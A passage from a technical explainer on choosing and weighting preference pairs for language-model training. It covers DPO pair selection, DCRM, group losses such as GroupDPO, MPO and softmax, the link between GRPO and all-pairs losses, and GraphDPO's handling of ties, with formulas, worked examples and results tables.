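Pairing the best response with the worst worked much better for Melikidze and colleagues, who collected responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 models of very different sizes. They picked one pair per prompt in several ways and used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the average gain on four tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat.

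| Pair | Average gain, in points |
|---|---:|
| Two random responses | 4.6 |
| Best of four random responses, with one of the other three | 3.6 |
| Two responses that both seem strong (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 |
| One that seems strong and one that seems weak (DRTS) | 12.7 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's | 13.7 |

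Training on the worst of 30 responses did no obvious harm here, perhaps because it was usually an ordinary answer from a weak model rather than a rare failure by a strong one. Training on the best and worst responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 28.9 points but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 1.6 points.

Two strong responses made a worse pair than two random ones, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding about pairs that are too close. Double Thompson sampling, which was developed to find the best option with few comparisons, did find good responses, but DPO needs a contrast between the two responses in a pair. DRTS, the method Melikidze and colleagues propose, draws two plausible sets of rewards from a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. It takes the highest response from one set and the lowest, rather than the highest, from the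 other. A judge then has to label only those two responses instead of all 30.

Always pairing a large model's response with a small model's, as *Olmo 3* does, gave the best DPO results. This pairing did much worse with other losses, including SimPO, and reward models trained on it scored far below those trained on random pairs. The best pair therefore depends on the loss and on whether the developer is training a reward model.

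### Measuring the quality of a pair

A large reward gap often comes with differences that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or layout. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that favors pairs with a large gap and few other differences:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Across the datasets Huang and Goyal tried, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement after DPO training, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone.

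They then used DCRM to pick pairs. With LLaMA-3.2-1B's own responses, five per prompt, this reduced the average reward gap by 15%, but also reduced the edit distance by 18% and the difference in log-probability by 47%. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length.

| Source of responses | LLaMA-2-7B, usual pair | LLaMA-2-7B, highest DCRM | LLaMA-3.2-1B, usual pair | LLaMA-3.2-1B, highest DCRM |
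|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model itself | 22.36% | 22.41% | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49% | 17.42% | 19.43% | 21.73% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.13% | 16.82% | 20.01% | 24.53% |

DCRM did better in every comparison, though only barely in one. The last row exaggerates its advantage, because the usual pair there came from one response per model, while DCRM could choose among several. In the other rows, the gain was at most 2.3 points.

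Similarity is useful only when the responses also differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the measure, LLaMA-2's win rate with its own responses fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered scores on two other benchmarks. Since the edit distance isn't adjusted for length, it probably also favors short responses.

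### One best response and several rejected ones

A developer can also keep a few responses instead of two. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them all. It kept the best response and a few rejected ones, then trained with a loss that contrasts the best with all of those rejected ones at once.

| Rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
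|---|---:|---:|
| The worst one (SimPO) | 47.6% | 34.6% |
| The several lowest-scoring | 50.8% | 35.3% |
| The lowest-scoring in each cluster | 52.4% | 39.4% |
| A set close in meaning to most of the bad responses | 51.6% | 37.9% |

The first row isn't directly comparable to the others, because it uses a different loss as well as fewer responses. The other rows differ only in which responses the method rejects. The lowest-scoring responses tended to resemble each other, so clustering responses by meaning and rejecting the worst in each cluster covers more kinds of mistake. This did better on both tests, especially on Arena-Hard's technical questions.

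The method in the last row chooses its rejected set so that responses, especially low-reward ones, are as close in meaning as possible to their nearest rejected response. Gupta and colleagues prove that this is the best choice if lowering one response's probability also lowers that of similar responses. In their experiments, the simpler clustering method did slightly better.

These methods all rely on an outside reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that relies on the policy instead. The method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's own scores, and then asks a judge to label those pairs. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update, though it did prevent some training runs of one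 small model, Gemma-2B, from collapsing. The policy's scores may be a poor guide to quality. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) reports better results from a statistical rule for choosing which pairs to label.

### When labelers disagree

If labelers disagree, the choice of pairs can change which response DPO scores higher, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, given enough comparisons, DPO scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the chance that a random labeler prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset. This chance depends on the alternatives, just as a chess player's win rate depends on the opponents.

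In their example, half the labelers are of type A and half of type B, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

When all labelers are pooled, response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons. Against response 3, however, response 1 wins 57.5% of comparisons and response 2 wins only 52.0%. Suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the dataset. DPO then prefers response 2 when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses. Above that share, it prefers response 1, which gains more from the extra comparisons with response 3. The labelers' preferences are the same in both cases, and response 2 still has the highest average reward.

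The frequencies matter because no single set of scores fits all three percentages. In log-odds, response 1 is 0.01 behind response 2, and response 2 is 0.08 ahead of response 3. Response 1 should therefore be 0.07 ahead of response 3, but in the data it is 0.30 ahead. DPO cannot match all three gaps, so it fits the most common pairs best.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for three political groups and calculated each possible answer's Borda count. A modest change in how often each answer served as the alternative put a different answer first.

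Any rule for picking pairs changes the alternatives in this way, so rules based on reward need more care when the labels come from several people or judges. Even when a single reward model supplies all the labels, the frequency of each pair can matter if the policy is too limited to fit all of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with only one parameter, so that raising the probability of one response lowers that of another. DPO reduced the untrained policy's average reward to 0.895 under one set of comparison counts, but raised it to 1.17 with ten comparisons of each pair. A language model has far more parameters, but it uses the same ones for every prompt and probably can't fit every pair either.

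## GroupDPO: using all responses without a quadratic number of model passes

Keeping one pair per prompt leaves most of the responses unused. Leng and colleagues developed GroupDPO to train on all K responses with a number of model passes proportional to K. Many earlier methods were limited to small groups because they stored every response's intermediate values at once, which GroupDPO avoids.

### One gradient per response

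Suppose a loss $L$ depends on the policy only through the K scores for a prompt. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \nabla s_i = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad c_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}.$$

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no gradient. Most of the computation goes into $\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, which takes a forward and a backward pass of the policy over response $i$. There are K of these gradients, whichever loss the developer chooses. The loss only determines the coefficients $c_i$, which are K scalars computed from the scores.

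In the all-pairs loss, a pair in which $i$ beats $j$ contributes $-\log\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. Its derivative is $-\sigma(s_j - s_i)$ with respect to $s_i$, and the same amount with the opposite sign with respect to $s_j$. If the loss averages over $M$ pairs, adding up the pairs that contain response $i$ gives

$$c_i = \frac{1}{M}\Big( \sum_{j \text{ better than } i} \sigma(s_i - s_j) \; - \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} \sigma(s_j - s_i) \Big).$$

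A negative coefficient makes a response more likely. The pushes in the earlier examples are these coefficients with the sign reversed.

The number of logistic functions still grows quadratically, but this is rarely a problem. *DimPO* (Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi, 2026) uses a loss much like LiPO's on lists of 4,096 items, which form over 8 million pairs. This is feasible because each score takes only a product of two short vectors instead of a run of a language model.

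### Running each response twice

Because every coefficient depends on the other responses' scores, the program must score all K responses before it can start the backward run for any of them. The backward run, which computes the gradient, needs the intermediate values, or *activations*, from the forward run. The obvious solution is to keep the activations of all K responses in memory. Leng and colleagues describe the resulting growth in memory as exponential, but it should be roughly linear, since each response adds one set of activations. Even linear growth soon fills a GPU when the responses are long.

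GroupDPO throws the activations away and runs the policy a second time:

1. Run the policy forward over every response, keeping only its log-probability.
2. Subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, computed earlier, and multiply by $\beta$ to get the scores.
3. Calculate the coefficient of each response from the scores, and from then on treat the coefficients as constants.
4. Run the policy forward and backward over one response at a time, multiply its gradient by its coefficient, and add it to a running total.
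5. Update the policy once with the total.

RankNet's faster version ran its network twice over each document in 2006 for the same reason.

For example, suppose A and B are good responses and C and D are bad ones, with no order inside either group. Their scores are again 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0. There are four usable pairs, with an average loss of 0.584. After step 3, the program replaces this loss with the weighted sum

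$$-0.168\,s_A - 0.262\,s_B + 0.250\,s_C + 0.180\,s_D.$$

Leng and colleagues call this the *surrogate* loss. Its value, −0.070, has no useful meaning, but its gradient at the current parameters exactly equals the gradient of the all-pairs loss. It also contains no products of scores, so the program can handle its four terms separately.

The match holds only until the policy changes, so the program has to recalculate the coefficients before each update. It also covers only the gradient, which is all that ordinary optimizers such as AdamW need, but a method that uses the curvature of the loss could behave differently.

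Leng and colleagues compared the surrogate's gradients with those from the ordinary calculation on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using four losses, two optimizers and groups of up to eight responses. In the first update, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was at least 0.96 and usually above 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. They attribute the difference to 16-bit arithmetic and the order in which the program processes the responses.

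### Passes and memory

The table compares three ways to compute the same all-pairs gradient for eight good and eight bad responses, which form 64 pairs. The *joint graph* method runs all the responses forward, keeps their activations, and then does a single backward pass. Pair expansion trains on each good-bad pair separately. The third method is GroupDPO's surrogate.

| Method | Forward runs only | Forward and backward runs | Fewest responses in memory at once | Relative computation |
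|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint graph | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Pair expansion | 0 | 128 | 2 | 8 |
| Surrogate | 16 | 16 | 1 | 1.3 |

The last column assumes that a backward run takes twice as much computation as a forward run, so the surrogate's extra forward run increases computation by a third. Programs often save memory by discarding most activations and recalculating them during the backward run, as Leng and colleagues did in their tests. Each full pass then includes a second forward run, so the surrogate's extra run increases computation by only about a quarter.

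For K responses split equally between good and bad, pair expansion takes K²/2 full passes, while the other two methods take K. The gap would be about twice as large with a full ranking. With one good response and one bad one, each response appears in only one pair, so the surrogate saves only memory.

Leng and colleagues compared the three methods on one 80 GB H100 GPU, using models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The joint graph's memory use rose with group size until larger groups or longer responses no longer fit. Pair expansion kept memory use fairly steady but was much slower. The surrogate's memory use hardly changed with group size, and it was only modestly slower than the joint graph. They ran each method at its smallest possible unit of work, which is one response for the surrogate and two for pair expansion.

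Handling responses one at a time also makes ordinary training tools easier to use. A program can pack short responses together or vary the batch size without keeping a prompt's responses in the same batch.

The same bottleneck arises when training protein models with DPO, where the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of labeled sequences. *g-DPO* groups similar sequences to remove redundant pairs and shares the likelihood calculations within groups. On three protein engineering tasks, its results were statistically indistinguishable from standard DPO's. Unlike the surrogate, it only approximates the all-pairs gradient.

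### Comparing one group with another

Once each response has a coefficient, there is no need for the loss to contain pairs at all. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, the predecessor of AMPO, proposed a set-level loss called MPO. Imagine drawing one response from the whole list with probability proportional to $e^{s}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that it comes from the good group $P$ rather than the bad group $N$:

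$$\ell_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in N} e^{s_j}}.$$

If A and B are the good group, the numerator is 2.718 + 1.221 = 3.940 and the denominator is 6.762, so the probability is 58.3% and the loss is 0.540. MPO is the same as DPO when each group has one response, and the same as the first stage of the Plackett-Luce loss when there is one good response and several bad ones.

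Leng and colleagues compare MPO and the all-pairs loss with two other losses. The *margin* loss applies DPO's formula to the two groups' average scores. The *softmax* loss, which Leng and colleagues adapted from a method for recommending products, compares each good response with the whole bad group at once and averages the results:

$$\ell_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \log \sigma\Big(s_i - \log \sum_{j \in N} e^{s_j}\Big).$$

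The four losses divide their effort differently:

| Response | All pairs | Margin | MPO | Softmax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (good, score 1.0) | +0.168 | +0.213 | +0.288 | +0.255 |
| B (good, score 0.2) | +0.262 | +0.213 | +0.129 | +0.349 |
| C (bad, score 0.6) | −0.250 | −0.213 | −0.269 | −0.390 |
| D (bad, score 0.0) | −0.180 | −0.213 | −0.148 | −0.214 |
| Loss | 0.584 | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.955 |

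The all-pairs and softmax losses push harder on B, the good response that is lagging behind. The margin loss pushes A and B equally because it depends only on their average. MPO pushes A more than twice as hard as B because it depends only on the good group's total, which a single very likely good response can make high enough.

At the start of training, however, all scores are zero, and the gradients of all four losses point in the same direction. With equally many good and bad responses, each loss raises every good response equally and lowers every bad one by the same amount. The softmax loss has a larger gradient at first, while the other three have identical gradients until the scores spread out.

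Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on UltraFeedback with Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both models reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 18.4%, compared with 16.9% and 16.6% with DPO. A version that contrasted one response with all the others reached 17.3% and 15.2%, so the second good response seems to help.

The gain looks larger when the model writes its own responses. Gupta and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and contrasted the best two with the worst two, which gave 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for the DPO baseline. But they took the baseline figure from the SimPO paper instead of training DPO on the same responses. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% by training the same model with DPO on the best and worst of five responses, so the real advantage may be closer to 4 points than 9.

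A weighted version, W-MPO, raised the Llama result further, to 52.1%. It adds a term to each response's score based on how far the response's reward is from the prompt's average. The paper's main text defines this term as always positive, so an unusually bad response gets a stronger downward push. But the appendix defines it as negative for bad responses, which weakens the push on the worst ones and works against the stated aim of emphasizing outliers.

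*DGPO* (2026) uses a similar loss for mathematical reasoning. It starts with 817 problems and generates a reverse version of each. For example, if the original asks for the average of some numbers, the reverse version might give the average and ask for their sum. Another model writes three solutions to each version. For the original question, the solutions to the original are the good group and the solutions to the reverse version are the bad group. For the reverse question, the groups are swapped.

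These six solutions form nine good-bad pairs, but *DGPO* makes a single comparison. It combines the scores in each group with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and applies a logistic loss to the difference between the two groups. If we remove its extra weights for consistency and uncertainty and set all scaling factors to 1, the loss is the same as MPO's but with a different score. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3.6 points across benchmarks. However, the bad responses are correct answers to the wrong question, so the result is little evidence of how the loss handles ordinary mistakes.

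### What MPO's bias bound assumes

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use several good responses. They define bias as the gap between two averages of some attribute, such as length: its average in the trained model's output, and its average over all acceptable responses. With $n$ good responses per prompt, their bound is

$$E[\text{bias}] \le \frac{v}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $v$ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute for any prompt. Quadrupling the number of good responses halves the bound.

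The theorem assumes that the attribute's variance is bounded, that the model can represent the true distribution, and that the good responses are independent draws from all acceptable responses. The best two of five aren't independent draws, because the reward model selects them. The proof also assumes that the trained model's average equals the average of the good responses in its training data. Supervised training on those responses might bring the two averages close, but MPO's loss doesn't require them to match, since the loss can keep falling while the model concentrates on one good response.

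Even if the assumptions held, extra good responses would matter less than the bound implies. The bias is a single average over all prompts, so independent errors on different prompts would largely cancel. Even with only one good response for each of 60,000 prompts, the typical error would be at most about $v/245$. The experiments are better evidence for MPO than this theorem.

### Results with up to 16 responses

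Leng and colleagues compared the losses on the same data. They took prompts from the dataset behind *Olmo 3*, collected responses from 16 models and scored them with a reward model. The highest-scoring responses became the good group and the lowest-scoring ones the bad group, after which they discarded the scores. Each prompt had 16 responses for the 4B and 7B models and eight for the 32B model. (B stands for billion parameters.)

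The table gives each model's average score across tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. Every method except those in the first two rows also used an extra term that makes good responses more likely.

| Method | Gemma 3, 4B | Olmo 3, 7B | Olmo 3.1, 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Supervised training on good responses | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
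| DPO on a random good-bad pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO on the best and worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

On the 7B model, the group losses scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than training on a random pair, but only 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than training on the best-worst pair. On the 32B model, the all-pairs loss scored 1.2 points above the best-worst pair, while the margin loss scored 0.9 below it. On the 4B model, no group loss did better than a random pair. These averages are too mixed to support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that group training consistently beats single pairs.

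The best-worst pair was also at a disadvantage on the two smaller models, because Leng and colleagues report it only with $\beta = 2$ but tried four values for random pairs and for each group loss. With $\beta = 2$ on the 4B model, the margin loss was the only group loss that beat the best-worst pair.

Most of the gain was in mathematics. Compared with training on a random pair, the group losses raised the 7B model's mathematics average by 4.6 to 6.1 points, while its average on the other tests changed by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. For the 32B model, the mathematics average rose by 4.9 to 7.0 points, but three of the four losses lowered the average on the other tests. Leng and colleagues used the mathematics tests to choose which saved version of each model to report. This may have favored mathematics, although they did it for every method.

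Group training also used far more computation. All methods on the 7B model ran for up to 1,139 updates with 128 prompts each, but a group of 16 contains eight times as many responses as a pair. DPO might have closed part of the gap with equal computation. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and DPO on Mistral-7B at equal training times, and MPO was ahead at every point they measured. MPO also did better with 25% of the prompts than DPO did with 50%, although both trained on about the same number of responses because MPO used four per prompt. So the benefit probably doesn't come only from extra computation, at least for small groups.

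Larger groups brought diminishing returns on the 7B model. The table shows the average score for each group size, where a single random pair scored 48.5:

| Responses per prompt | Margin | MPO | All pairs | Softmax |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Going from eight to 16 responses doubled the model passes but raised the all-pairs result by only 0.3 points, and the softmax result fell. The margin loss seems to need large groups, but it used a $\beta$ of 15, which had worked best for 16 responses. A single random pair with that $\beta$ scored only 43.3, so a different value might have worked better for the margin loss with smaller groups.

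Leng and colleagues also tried training on newly generated responses. A 4B Qwen 3 model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program sorted them into right and wrong groups, which could differ in size. The average mathematics score was 45.7 with one pair per prompt and 46.6 to 47.6 with the group losses.

The four losses were usually within 1 or 2 points of each other in these experiments, possibly in part because they share the same starting direction. The all-pairs loss did best on the two Olmo models, but its lead was too small to make it a clear choice for other models.

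### Collapse without a likelihood term

The term for good responses made a much larger difference than the choice of loss. It is a supervised loss, the negative average log-probability per token of each good response. Without it, all four group losses ruined the 7B model:

| Method, with β = 2 | Final score with the term | Final score without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO on a random pair | 48.3 | 45.6 |
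| Margin | 47.8 | 2.1 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 4.5 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 50.0 | 8.8 |

These models improved at first and then deteriorated. After 200 to 300 of the 1,139 updates, they still scored between 42 and 46. During training, the good responses became much less likely relative to the reference model.

This can happen because all four losses depend only on differences between scores, which makes their coefficients add up to zero. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making both groups less likely, as long as the bad responses fall faster. The lost probability goes to texts outside the list, whose quality the loss does not measure.

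The likelihood term adds a steady upward push on the good responses. These experiments average the score over the tokens in a response, so the term adds $1/\beta$ to the total push on the good group. With $\beta = 2$, A and B would each get another 0.25, about as much as they get from the comparisons. This takes no extra model pass because it only changes two coefficients.

The reason a random pair was so much more stable on the 7B model is less clear. Leng and colleagues found that group losses separate good and bad responses further than a random pair does with the same $\beta$, so perhaps they also push the policy further from its starting point. Removing the term also hurt DPO with random pairs on the 4B model, whose final score fell from 31.3 to 24.1. The effect was milder with fresh responses, lowering the group losses' best scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points. PRO had also needed an anchor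 in its experiments, although it had no reference model.

### When the pairs cancel out

For some losses, even the quadratic arithmetic disappears. Let $r_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $l_i$ its log-probability under the policy. Suppose each pair contributes the product of the two differences, so that it favors a larger gap in log-probability when the gap in reward is larger. Then

$$\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(l_i - l_j) = K \sum_{i=1}^{K} (r_i - \bar r)\, l_i,$$

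where $\bar r$ is the average reward. To see why, collect everything on the left that multiplies $l_i$. This is the sum of $r_i - r_j$ over all the other responses, which equals $Kr_i$ minus the total reward, or $K(r_i - \bar r)$.

For example, if A, B, C and D have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and their log-probabilities differ by the same amounts as their scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0, the six pairwise products are 0.24, 0.20, 0.80, −0.08, 0.10 and 0.18, which add up to 1.44. The right-hand side gives the same total with only four terms: 4 × (0.40 + 0.02 − 0.06 + 0) = 1.44.

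The right-hand side is the basis of *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method widely used for tasks with checkable answers. GRPO samples K responses, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to the result, called the *advantage*. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the differences between a response's reward and those of the rest of its group gives exactly the Dr. GRPO advantage. So GRPO can be seen as training on all pairs, although it never forms them.

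DPO's logistic loss isn't linear, so its pairs don't cancel in this way. But at the start of training, when all scores are zero, every pair pushes the preferred response up by one half and the other down by one half. With a full ranking, the total push on each response is half its wins minus half its losses. This is the same direction Dr. GRPO would give with evenly spaced rewards.

If the two methods use the same log-probabilities, they also start in the same direction for right and wrong answers, but they weight prompts differently. Suppose one prompt has four right answers out of eight and another has only one. Averaging the all-pairs loss over pairs gives both prompts equal weight at the start. GRPO gives the second prompt 66% of the first one's weight, and Dr. GRPO gives it 44%. Summing the pair losses would reproduce Dr. GRPO's weighting, because the prompts have 16 and 7 usable pairs.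 If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal in either method.

DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. A GRPO advantage depends only on the rewards, so it does not shrink as the policy's scores change. GRPO therefore relies on newly sampled responses and on limits to how far each update can move the policy.

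Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, build that kind of shrinking push into group-based reinforcement learning. They show that a GRPO update is the first step toward a target distribution over the K responses, where each response's share is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for Dr. GRPO and the standard deviation of the rewards for GRPO. Their method, LPO, calculates this target explicitly, and in its main new version the push on each response is its target share minus its current share.

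With the four rewards above and $\tau = 1$, the target shares are 36%, 26%, 22% and 16%. Each response starts with 25%, so LPO's first pushes are +0.108, +0.015, −0.033 and −0.089. Dr. GRPO's pushes, divided by K in the same way, are +0.100, +0.025, −0.025 and −0.100. LPO's pushes always add up to zero, none can exceed 1 in size, and they all shrink to zero as the policy approaches the target.

LPO takes no more computation than GRPO, and Qu and colleagues report that it reaches higher accuracy during training on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. LPO's loss resembles the softmax loss that did poorly in LiPO's experiments, but LPO samples new responses throughout training and measures each score relative to the policy that generated them.

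With only two responses, the identity contains a single pair, which makes GRPO similar to DPO. *It Takes Two* develops this connection and studies GRPO with two responses per prompt, which researchers had considered too few.

Giving the pairs unequal weights breaks the identity. Lee and colleagues do this because rewards from a language-model judge are uncertain. They replace each reward with a range, calibrated on a small set of labeled responses, and give less weight to pairs whose ranges are wide:

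$$A_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(m_i - m_j).$$

Here $m$ is the middle of a response's range, $h$ is half its width, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight falls. In the paper's example, three responses have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The second is slightly below average, so Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.007. But the first response's range is wide, so the second's loss to it gets a weight of only 0.72, while its win over the third gets 0.94. The second response's advantage becomes +0.002. A program has to go through the pairs to calculate this advantage, but it still runs the policy only once per response to compute the gradient.

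## GraphDPO: rankings with ties and responses that cannot be compared

A program that checks final answers gives only two grades, right and wrong, so many of a prompt's responses are tied. A program that runs code against a set of tests gives more grades, but ties are still common. The Plackett-Luce loss needs a strict order, so a developer who uses it has to rank tied responses arbitrarily. MPO and the other losses that divide responses into a good group and a bad group avoid this, but they can't use more than two grades. GraphDPO allows any number of grades and any number of tied responses within each grade.

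### What an arbitrary order adds to the gradient

Suppose A and B are right answers and C and D are wrong ones, with the same scores as before: 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0. Four strict orders agree with these grades. If the developer happens to store the order A, B, C, D, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes the responses as follows:

| Response | A picked from all four | B picked from B, C, D | C picked from C, D | Total |
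|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +0.598 | – | – | +0.598 |
| B | −0.181 | +0.698 | – | +0.517 |
| C | −0.269 | −0.451 | +0.354 | −0.366 |
| D | −0.148 | −0.247 | −0.354 | −0.750 |

The grades don't support three of these pushes. The first choice lowers B for losing to A, although both are right, and the last choice raises C and lowers D, although both are wrong.

The arbitrary order can change the totals a lot. If the developer stores B, A, D, C instead, the totals are +0.107 for A, +0.819 for B, −1.244 for C and +0.317 for D. Training then raises D, a wrong answer, about three times as strongly as A, a right one.

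Drawing a new order each time would do less harm, because the last choice would then lower C and raise D by 0.146 on average, which brings their scores closer. The all-pairs loss avoids the problem if the program leaves out tied pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

### Layers of tied responses

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, represent a prompt's preferences as a graph, in which an *edge* runs from a better response to a worse one. GraphDPO works as follows:

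1. Sample K responses from the current policy and grade them.
2. Put responses with the same grade in the same layer.
3. Draw an edge from each response to every response in a lower layer, and none within a layer.
4. For each response with something below it, compute the probability of picking it from a set containing only itself and everything below it.
5. Average the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

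The loss for response $i$ is therefore

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ below } i} e^{s_j}\Big) - s_i.$$

In the example, GraphDPO compares A with C and D but not with B. A's probability of being picked is 2.718/5.540, or 49.1%, which gives a loss of 0.712. GraphDPO also compares B with C and D, and B's loss is 1.197. No response ranks below C or D, so GraphDPO averages only the losses for A and B, which gives 0.955.

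The pushes are +0.255 for A, +0.349 for B, −0.390 for C and −0.214 for D. The softmax loss in the GroupDPO comparison gave the same figures because the two losses are identical with two layers. GraphDPO is the same as DPO for a single untied pair, and the same as the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K−1 for a strict ranking.

When there are ties, the loss only approximates a Plackett-Luce likelihood. With these scores, the Plackett-Luce model gives A and B a 21.0% chance of taking the top two places in either order, while the product of GraphDPO's two probabilities is 14.8%. Liu and colleagues therefore call the loss a surrogate, except in special cases such as a strict ranking. The approximation matters little when a program assigns the grades, because there is no hidden ranking to recover.

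In the paper's example with three layers, two of eight programs pass all their tests, three pass 60% of them and three pass none. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are joined by an edge. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, each perfect program has a 1/7 chance of being picked and each middling one has a 1/4 chance. Before averaging, the loss pushes the score of each perfect program by +0.857, each middling one by +0.464 and each failure by −1.036.

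GraphDPO thus raises the probability of a program that fails 40% of its tests more than half as strongly as it raises that of a perfect program. The all-pairs loss would raise it only a sixth as strongly, because the program's three wins and two losses nearly cancel. Which loss is better probably depends on how often the policy writes perfect programs.

### Running sums and partial orders

Every response in a layer has the same responses below it, so a program can share the work:

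1. Add up $e^{s}$ within each layer.
2. Go from the bottom layer to the top, keeping a running total of everything below each layer.
3. For each response, add its own $e^{s}$ to the total below it, take the logarithm and subtract its score.

In the four-response example, the total for C and D is 2.822. The program computes it once and uses it for both A and B. The number of operations grows linearly with K, however many layers there are.

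This saving applies only to the arithmetic on scores, not to the model passes. Liu and colleagues used a simple quadratic-time loop in their experiments because the arithmetic was negligible compared with the model passes.

Some pairs of responses are neither ranked nor tied. A developer might call one program better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Under this rule, a program that passes tests 1 and 2 and a program that passes only test 3 have no edge between them. The resulting ranking is a *partial order*, in which some pairs have no defined preference.

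The formula for $\ell_i$ still works for a partial order, but responses may no longer have the same set of responses below them. The program then has to process each edge individually, with up to K(K−1)/2 edges in total.

Liu and colleagues tested only layered graphs. They put programs that pass the same number of tests in the same layer, even if the programs pass different tests. But in the example above, they would rank the first program higher because it passes two tests and the other passes one. Their experiments therefore cover only a limited kind of incomparability.

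### When a tie is evidence

GraphDPO does not directly push the scores of tied responses together or apart. This is reasonable for two correct answers, since one may be much better explained than the other. But if a person reads two responses and calls them equally good, the tie is evidence that their scores should be close.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this evidence by replacing the Bradley-Terry model with one of two older models that give ties their own probability. In the *Rao-Kupper model*, response 1 wins with probability $\sigma(s_1-s_2-\alpha)$, response 2 wins with probability $\sigma(s_2-s_1-\alpha)$, and they tie with the remaining probability. The paper sets $\alpha = \log 3$, so that two responses with $s_1 = s_2$ tie half the time.

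For A and B, whose scores differ by 0.8, the model gives a 43% chance that A wins, a 13% chance that B wins and a 44% chance of a tie. If the label is a tie, training lowers A's score and raises B's by 0.296. The *Davidson model* also moves the scores of tied responses closer together, but less strongly. Both models were already known in web search, and *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) derives their gradients.

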